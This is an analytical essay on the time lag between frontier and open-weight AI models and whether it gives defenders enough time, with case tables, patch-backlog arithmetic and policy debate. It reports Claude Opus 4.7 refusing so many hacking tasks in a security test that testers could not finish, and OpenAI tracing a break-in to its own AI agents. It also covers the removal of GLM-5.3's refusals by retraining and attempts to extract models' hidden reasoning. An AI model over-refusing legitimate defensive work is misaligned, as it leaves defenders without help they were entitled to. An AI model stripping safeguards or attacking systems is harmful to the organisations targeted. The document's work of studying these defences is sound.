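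Filtering has similar limits in models that specialise in proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at predictions about viruses while mostly preserving their other abilities. In larger models, the effect was greater and reversing it took more resources. But even for the largest model tested, someone who had the missing data and knew how to retrain a model could reverse the effect with few resources.

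A novice has neither, so filtering should work best against the people whom AI might help most. But it takes only one skilled person to retrain the model and publish the result, as happened when GLM-5.3's refusals were removed. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work than removing refusals, but nobody has measured how many months the extra work would add.

Filtering can also deprive defenders of a useful research tool. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that concentrates the hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete version for trusted researchers. Either method works only if every leading open-weight developer uses it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and a single unfiltered model of similar quality would end the delay.

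## The cases compared, and what a shorter lag would change

In these cases, longer adaptation windows did not reliably mean that defences were ready. The two longest windows, about five years each, came before the Soviet atomic bomb and before free image generators, and in both cases the main defences arrived after the capability had spread. Mozilla, by contrast, repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox within weeks of getting Mythos Preview.

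| Case | Warning | First frontier system | Wide availability | Window | Defence time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Sept 1944 | July 1945 | Aug 1949 (Soviet test) | Almost 5 years | Over 6 years (civil defence agency) | Late, but few Soviet bombs until 1953 |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | Feb 2019 | Aug to Nov 2019 | 6 to 9 months | Unknown (no detector was accurate enough) | Not ready, but little misuse seen |
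| Sexual deepfakes | 2017 | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Aug 2022 | About 5 years | About 9 years (EU ban) | Years late |
| Voice cloning | Jan 2023 | VALL-E, Jan 2023 | Jan 2023 | Near zero | 13 months (robocall ruling), other measures unfinished | Late |
| Building exploits | April 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Aug 2026 | 143 days | Weeks at some companies, probably years for open source | Mixed |
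| PHP flaws | 20 Oct 2026 | Closed models, Aug 2026 | 17 Oct 2026 (first recorded attack) | Minus 3 days | Over a week | Late, with few confirmed break-ins |
| Hacking run by closed models | Nov 2025 | Claude Code, Sept 2025 | Sept 2025 (spies), March to April 2026 (organised crime) | Minus 2 months, 4 to 5 months | Unknown | Break-ins before the warning |
| Biological weapons | April 2025 | None shown for laboratory work | Not yet | Still open | 30 months (US rule on buying DNA) | No known attack |

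The defence times are rough. Each runs from the warning to the arrival of one important measure, not to the point when people were safe.

### Why some defences were ready

Having someone responsible for the defence helped. Mozilla controls Firefox's code, and the few companies that make DNA-screening software could each update their own product before researchers published a way past it. Nobody had comparable responsibility for defending against sexual deepfakes or scam calls. But responsibility alone was not enough. The American government was responsible for preparing the country for a Soviet bomb, and it prepared late because its analysts didn't expect one until 1953.

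A clearer difference between the fast and slow cases is whether the fix could be installed centrally. Google could block eMudhra's weak keys for all Chrome users at once, whereas PHP's fix helped each organisation only after it had found and updated its own servers.

Visible harm did not guarantee a quick response. Deepfake pornography was easy to see from 2017, but its victims had little power over legislators. Regulators acted within weeks of the fake Biden calls, but in that case the victim was a president and an old law already covered artificial voices. Nobody could yet point to a victim of GPT-2, so platforms had little reason to act.

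Leaks and copying shortened several windows. Spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two, two students published a copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release, and details of the PHP exploit leaked before the fix was ready. The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights mattered much less because Stability AI was about to publish them. None of the eight cases involved the theft of a leading closed language model's weights, so we can't infer from them how quickly such a theft would spread a capability.

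### Halving and doubling the lag

Exposure is the time between wide availability and the finished defence. If defenders don't change their timetable, a shorter lag means that exposure starts earlier.

| Defence | Actual lag | Exposure at half the lag | Exposure at the actual lag | Exposure at double the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on tools for sexual deepfakes | 4 months | 53 months | 51 months | 47 months |
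| Basic cyber protections, if finished in April 2028 | 5 months | 22 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| A six-month repair programme begun when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 5 months | 4 months | 1 month | 0 |
| American civil defence agency | 49 months | 40 months | 15 months | 0 |

The April 2028 date is Jason Clinton's guess at how long security chiefs must hold on, and the repair programme is an invented example.

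The zero for civil defence is misleading. Truman created the agency after the Soviet test, and would probably have created it later if the test had come later. When people prepare only after a shock, they are exposed for as long as they take to react, and a longer lag only postpones that period. The same is partly true of the EU ban, which legislators added after the Grok scandal.

Defences against sexual deepfakes and cloned voices would have been late at any plausible lag. Doubling the lag for image generators would have cut the exposure by about 8%, sparing some victims for four months. For voice cloning the lag was close to zero, so doubling it would have gained almost nothing. A reliable detector for GPT-2's text would also have been late, because a few more months would not have produced one that was right 99.9% of the time, but the lateness did little damage.

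A few months can decide whether a defence is ready in time when preparing it takes about as long as the lag. Suppose the warning comes with the frontier model and the lag is six months. Halving or doubling the lag then changes the result only for defences that take between three and twelve months, since faster ones would be ready and slower ones late regardless. Repairs at a well-staffed software company may take that long or less, as may buying masks and air filters once someone has approved the money.

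In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, suggest that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead in the case of Mythos. That is plausible for companies like Mozilla but much too optimistic for volunteer projects with a long backlog of repairs.

Early warning matters more than the lag when attackers don't wait for an open model. The spies who used Claude Code began two months before the public warning, and a longer wait for an open equivalent would not have helped their targets. PHP's users also needed more notice, but attackers would have learned from a public warning where to look.

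Biology depends on early warning for a different reason: its defences take so long to put in place. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make this point about vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure. If a frontier model first gives novices substantial help in the laboratory in January 2027 and an open model follows six months later, the American rule on buying synthetic DNA, which takes full effect in October 2027, would be three months late. With a lag of three months the rule would be six months late, and with a lag of twelve months it would be in time. But the government issued the rule 15 months after its own deadline, so meeting that deadline would have gained more time than the six months gained by doubling the lag.

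### What could change the lag

Distillation is probably the strongest force shortening the lag, though it has limits. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with a tenth of the computing power could keep up with the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Ho doubts that the poorer companies can keep up by inventing better methods, because the richer ones can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Copying published ideas helps the poorer companies, but the leaders can copy those ideas too.

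Distillation favours the followers more clearly. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its own R1, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of the tenfold disadvantage. He adds that developers still need to train reasoning models on practice tasks, where a model learns by trial and error.

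People disagree about how much of the present short lag is due to distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, an American official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited better engineering, algorithms and data.

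Some lag would remain even if followers understood every new method immediately, because they would still have to train a model. Ho estimates that a new training run would take perhaps three months. The minimum lag may be shorter when a developer only has to train an existing model further. Z.ai did this for GLM-5.3, which it announced 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

Cheaper training and open releases by leading developers would also shorten the lag. Better tools are harder to anticipate. If someone found a way to make already downloaded models much better at hacking, as Toner fears, no later restriction on releases or chips could undo it.

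Several developments could lengthen the lag. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Ho quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Leading companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research, and if they keep those models private, rivals can't distil them.

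Open releases might become rarer, though companies' decisions about them are hard to forecast. When Ho wrote in April 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba was leaning towards closed models, and Meta appeared to be backing away from the open models it had championed in 2024, though it still planned to open some eventually. Baidu, another Chinese company, had moved the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with an open one.

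### Which way the lag is moving

The lag has shrunk over several years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took over a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 came four months after the first closed reasoning models. Open models appeared to catch up in 2024 partly because the leaders were advancing slowly. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI was then making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

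There is weak evidence that the lag in general ability has grown since early 2025. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months to four, which is well within the margin of error. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a larger increase. For each benchmark, it measures the time from when a closed model passes a given score, say 40%, to when an open model does. On this measure, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has since grown to between four and six months on public benchmarks and between eight and ten on private ones.

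The private tests are probably closer to the truth, but the analysis rests on only about 110 comparisons. An AI model made most of the decisions about which comparisons to keep, though people checked them and overruled some. Faulty outside hosting may also have lowered the open models' scores. A simpler comparison in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a much shorter lag. It puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind a closed model with the same score on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis.

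AISI's findings suggest that the lag in cyber ability, by contrast, shortened between 2025 and 2026. It is uncertain whether the lag will change in future, so the best assumption for planning is that it will stay near its present length, with a real possibility that it halves or doubles for any particular skill.

### Delaying open releases

Delaying open releases gains time only if every capable open-weight developer waits, and it hurts users, including defenders, who want a cheap model that they can run privately and adapt. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes that Z.ai launched a service for finding flaws in code alongside GLM-5.3, and that the model could give companies a cheaper way to secure their systems.

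Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the defences that stop one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The evidence of October 2026 favours Papadatos, since even a finished fix took more than a week to reach many PHP servers. But his point is about speed, so it is a better argument for a delay than for a permanent ban.

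The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions are the greater danger because they would harm innovation and liberty. It also argues that open models protect people from governments that interfere with their access to information and services. The American order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 gives this argument some support, because nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in that way.

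A delay is also hard to enforce, because an American rule would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models lead the field. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend that CAISI develop tests for open models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. They fear that without such tests, frightened officials will see a ban as their only option.

### Limits on distillation and chips

Closed developers can make their models harder to copy. A model's hidden reasoning is valuable training material because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the protection doesn't cover the ordinary answers customers see. Rivals can learn from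 those too, and may not need many. Reuters found that Chinese researchers had used about 5,000 of o1's answers to build a training set for one of Alibaba's models. A few thousand requests are much harder to spot than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

Stricter limits would also restrict legitimate work, because distillation is a common and legal technique. According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would do nothing about the Chinese companies and suggests that American developers could distil frontier models too. His proposal might help American companies compete, but it would shorten the lag further.

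Controls on chips limit who can train a leading model, and the American government announced further restrictions on China on 16 November 2026. The controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials who clamp down too hard could alienate allies. Toner told Wiblin that there had been little agreement on what the controls were supposed to achieve. *You can't export control the future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that relying too much on keeping chips from adversaries would weaken national security, and that hardening and monitoring the systems in use matters more. This seems right for criminals, because chip controls may postpone the first capable open model but do almost nothing once people can download it.

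### The case against restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen abilities may justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

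Their argument starts from the lag, which they put at a few months at most. Like Toner, they think controls modelled on those for uranium would not work for AI. A government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these restrictions would all fail at once, and a society that had relied on them would suffer more damage than one that had not.

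They would put the effort into resilience instead. Their main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders gained more from them than attackers did. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a fuzzer mainly finds flaws, while the ability that worried Anthropic was turning a flaw into a complete attack.

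Kapoor and Narayanan accept some delay. They say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They call chip controls a modest measure but far less effective at stopping wide access. Their position is therefore close to Toner's. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, which the American government does badly. The EU took four years to legislate against deepfake tools, which suggests that it has the same difficulty. Their argument is therefore a stronger case against permanent restriction than for expecting defences to appear in time.

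### Earlier warning, faster defences and recovery

Better forecasting costs little compared with the other measures, since it mostly requires trials, test environments and skilled staff. But nobody has to act on a forecast, as the years of warning about deepfakes show. Forecasting also depends on companies reporting what they find. Shaw, Herzog and Potter observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if governments respond to bad news with sudden bans, a company that discovers a dangerous biological ability may hesitate to tell them. Harsh measures meant to lengthen the lag could therefore leave governments with less warning.

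Installing defences faster helps however long the lag is, because it shortens the defence time. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual. Such systems would have the same problem with false alarms as the GPT-2 detectors. The larger difficulty is labour, because thousands of organisations would have to test and install updates, and many have no security staff.

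Recovery planning is the only one of these measures that still works after the others have failed. A hospital with tested backups and a way to treat patients using paper records can survive an attack whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. Recovery plans are easy to cut from a budget because they need regular drills and spare equipment that may never be used. They also cover only losses that can be repaired, so backups can restore a hospital's records but can't make a patient's file private again once it has been published.

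## A one-time head start or a lasting advantage for defenders

A head start is different from a lasting advantage, but people often confuse the two. Some people argue that defenders don't have to be ready by the time a capability becomes widely available, because defenders will always have better models than attackers.

A bank that repaired its software in the 143 days before GLM-5.3 came out was using a head start. If it now checks its new code every week with a closed model that is better than GLM-5.3, it is relying on a lasting advantage. To keep that advantage, it has to keep paying for the model and acting on the results. A defender can have either without the other. For example, if someone leaked a leading model's weights on its first day, defenders would have no head start, but they might still have better models a year later.

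Toner has heard people argue that only the frontier matters, because defenders could use a GPT-6-level model to stop GPT-5-level hacks, or Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as only one way to use the adaptation buffer. She also recommends building defensive tools that improve as models do. A company with such a tool only has to switch to the new model, which makes it much easier to keep a lead.

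### When both sides search harder

Better models help attackers too, so a lead is worth more in some situations than in others. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this with a simple model of *zero-days*, flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

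usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N.

The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender finds as many | Usable if the defender finds twice as many, up to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, where a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because the attacker can go around it. A two-to-one lead for the defender halves the attacker's best result and makes the system safe sooner, but there is still an early period in which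 better tools on both sides make attacks easier.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might have this effect. Some evidence now supports this. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they suggest an attacker with a similar tool would find many flaws that defenders have already fixed.

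A more serious simplification is the assumption that nobody adds new flaws while the two sides search. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools would decisively favour defenders in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

### Old flaws, repairs and new code

That condition is easier to examine by tracking the number of flaws over time. Let B₀ be the number of existing flaws that attackers' models could find. New code adds n such flaws a month, and defenders remove r a month, counting a flaw as removed only when users have installed the fix. After t months, the number left is

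B = B₀ + (n − r) × t,

or zero once the backlog is gone. If r is greater than n, that takes B₀ ÷ (r − n) months. Suppose a large program starts with 1,200 flaws and new code adds 50 a month.

| Flaws removed per month | Left after a five-month lag | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 950 | 24 months |
| 40 | 1,250 | Never |

At 300 repairs a month, the head start is just long enough to fix the old flaws. Afterwards, new code still adds 50 flaws a month. If each one stays open for an average of two months before users install the fix, about 100 are open at any time (50 × 2). From then on, the defender needs a lasting advantage to keep finding new flaws before attackers do.

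Defenders can best use a lead in AI capability before they release their software. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos Preview will eventually let developers catch flaws before shipping their code. A developer with a better model than the attacker's could fix most of the flaws the attacker would find, although the two models may miss different ones.

A single head start is enough only if defenders can clear the backlog of vulnerabilities before it ends, fixes reach users quickly, and the code hardly changes afterward. Few programs meet all three conditions. Browsers install fixes quickly but get new code all the time. The software in a water plant may stay the same for years, but it is among the hardest to update.

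Even unchanged code can need more repairs when a stronger model finds flaws that an earlier one missed, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox showed. So each large improvement in attackers' models can create a new backlog of repairs, which is why Toner speaks of a buffer for each capability.

Changes elsewhere can also make old code dangerous. Hackaday describes a flaw that appears when OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, runs with a software library called musl. In 2012 musl's developers made a password function return an asterisk when it failed, and soon afterwards made it fail on very long passwords. In 2016 OpenSSH's developers, while fixing a different security flaw, started running that function for accounts that have no valid password. An asterisk is also a common way to mark an account as locked, so on some systems the function's result for a password of 257 characters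 or more would match that mark and open the account.

### What the 2026 figures show

Anthropic's figures for open-source software roughly indicate the rate of repair. The security firm Tuskira analysed about the first nine weeks, up to May, in a study covered by Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). The second row is derived from the November totals on Anthropic's dashboard.

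| Period in 2026 | Reported per day | Fixed per day | Reports per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| About nine weeks to May | 25 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| 22 May to 2 November | 21 | 3.2 | 6.6 |

The rate of repair roughly doubled. Part of the increase was inevitable, because maintainers had barely had time to act on the first reports. Anthropic removed duplicates from its November total, so the second row slightly understates how many reports maintainers received.

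Maintainers still receive far more reports than they can handle, but most of the flaws were presumably there before anyone reported them, so the backlog doesn't show that software is getting less safe. Safety depends on whether maintainers fix flaws faster than new code adds them, and the dashboard doesn't show how fast new code adds them. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects, up from 281 in May. The fixes since May come to roughly one per project every five to seven months. If a typical project adds serious flaws faster than that, these fixes alone are not reducing the total. Maintainers also fix flaws that other people report, so the overall balance between fixes and new flaws is probably better than these figures suggest.

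Installing the fixes uses up most of the head start. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to a working fix on a company's systems, including two to six weeks of testing for ordinary software. At three months per fix, only flaws reported in about the first seven weeks of the head start would have been fixed on companies' systems before GLM-5.3 came out. At five months, even fixes for flaws reported on the first day would have come too late.

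Installing fixes faster is risky, because a fix may break something else. In mid-November Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration all had outages within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, take the outages as a sign that rushed fixes are causing damage, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. They also report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos. Volunteers can rarely bring in extra help like that. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to 70.

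Most published flaws never lead to an attack. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecast about 66,000 published flaws for 2026. The count passed 100,000 on 13 November. But FIRST also expected the number needing urgent attention to stay roughly flat (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

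Defenders who can identify the few flaws that attackers are likely to exploit have a much smaller backlog to clear. They still need to fix those flaws quickly, because half of all exploited flaws were attacked within 80 days of publication, down from 120 days the year before. These figures predate the release of GLM-5.3. Attackers leave many flaws alone partly because exploits are hard to build, so a cheap model that builds them could raise the share of flaws that attackers use.

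FIRST's count also omits many flaws in small programs that people generate with AI and soon discard. No public database records those flaws, though they can still let an attacker in. If such programs become common, n could rise even while established projects become safer.

### A shorter lag with a larger lead

A head start depends on how many months the lag lasts, while a lasting advantage depends on how much better the defender's model is. The two can move in opposite directions. If ability, measured as the length of task a model can handle, doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, the frontier leads by a factor of

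lead = 2^(L ÷ d).

If widely available models lag the frontier by eight months, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, frontier models can handle tasks twice as long as widely available ones can. If the lag falls to six months and the doubling time to 4.7 months, they can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Defenders then have two months less to prepare, but their models are further ahead.

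Something like this may have happened in hacking. AISI's estimated lag of six to ten months for 2025, combined with its earlier doubling time of eight months, implies a lead of a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Its later estimated lag of four to seven months, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, implies a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. The ranges overlap too much to show that the lead grew, but there is no sign that it shrank along with the lag.

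The formula assumes that open models follow the same curve as closed models, only later. If open models improve at a different rate, the lag and the lead both keep changing, and today's values are of little use for predicting next year's. A model that can handle tasks 2.4 times as long also won't necessarily find 2.4 times as many flaws.

Faster progress would therefore affect some defenders very differently from others. A company that automatically checks code and ships updates can use a larger lead, but a hospital that needs five months to test and install an update mainly loses time.

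### Bodies and habits

A developer can repair millions of copies of a program over the internet, but a vaccine, even one that a better model designed in a day, still has to go through trials, be manufactured and reach each person. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a model that excels at predicting proteins could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In fields where better models eventually stop being more useful, defenders would have no lead, so safety would depend on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

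In biology, AI may favour attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that found that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that defensive tools can help attackers, just as software for finding flaws does. Better models also give defenders little protection against voice-cloning scams when safety depends on a frightened parent remembering to hang up and call back.

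In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for defences that work whoever has the best model. He wants to speed up technology that protects people more than it helps attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He worries that when attacking is easy, somebody will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. He also thinks central authorities can themselves be dangerous, so he doesn't want safety to depend on "the good guys" having control.

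He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Filters clean the air in most buildings, and pocket testers detect the new virus after a software update. Enough people put on masks or stay at home when their testers warn them that the outbreak dies out within two months. The filters would work against the next virus too, so part of this advantage lasts without anyone having to stay ahead in AI.

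Such defences take years to build, and Buterin says the objection he found most compelling was that dangerous AI may arrive sooner. He would first try legal liability, possibly including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. That would give a water company a strong reason to install its updates, though a small company might be unable to afford either the security work or the damages. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Such a cut would deliberately create a head start, which even Buterin, a strong supporter of lasting defences, thinks may be necessary.

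*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly concludes that, in computer security, deciding which side currently has the advantage is of less use, because the aim in either case is to shift the advantage towards defence.

### Whether defenders really have the better model

Companies at the frontier may have better models than criminals while most potential victims use none. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defence. If a defender finds none of its own flaws, an attacker can use every one it discovers, even if Anthropic or OpenAI has a better model. A small organisation still benefits from its suppliers' fixes, but these don't cover its own mistakes, such as weak passwords or a forgotten old server.

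Attackers also need only one success, so a defender that fixes 90% of its flaws can still lose. But a complete attack often has to get through several protections, which is probably why Epoch AI's attempts on Chrome failed. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of getting past each of three independent protections has only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of getting past all three. Real protections are less independent, since one stolen administrator password may open several of them. Anthropic recommends protections such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, which help even when a particular fix comes too late.

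Safeguards can also keep defenders from using the best models. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks in a SaferAI test that the testers couldn't finish. Refusals also led Hugging Face to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own AI agents, so the attacker probably had a stronger model than the defender.

The incident shows that having the better model doesn't guarantee being allowed to use it in an emergency, though one incident can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Open models also suit defenders who don't want to send confidential records to another company, and Cisco has released open-weight models made specifically to find flaws in code. Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders. He expects the surge in discovered flaws to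 level off, but only after a long time. That is consistent with a finite backlog of flaws, but new code and stronger models could keep adding to it.

A policy that delays open models to protect the head start also takes a tool away from some defenders. Developers of closed models can reduce that loss by giving defenders access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals, but they have to apply. A hospital that has not applied before its network is breached may have to rely on whatever open model it can download.
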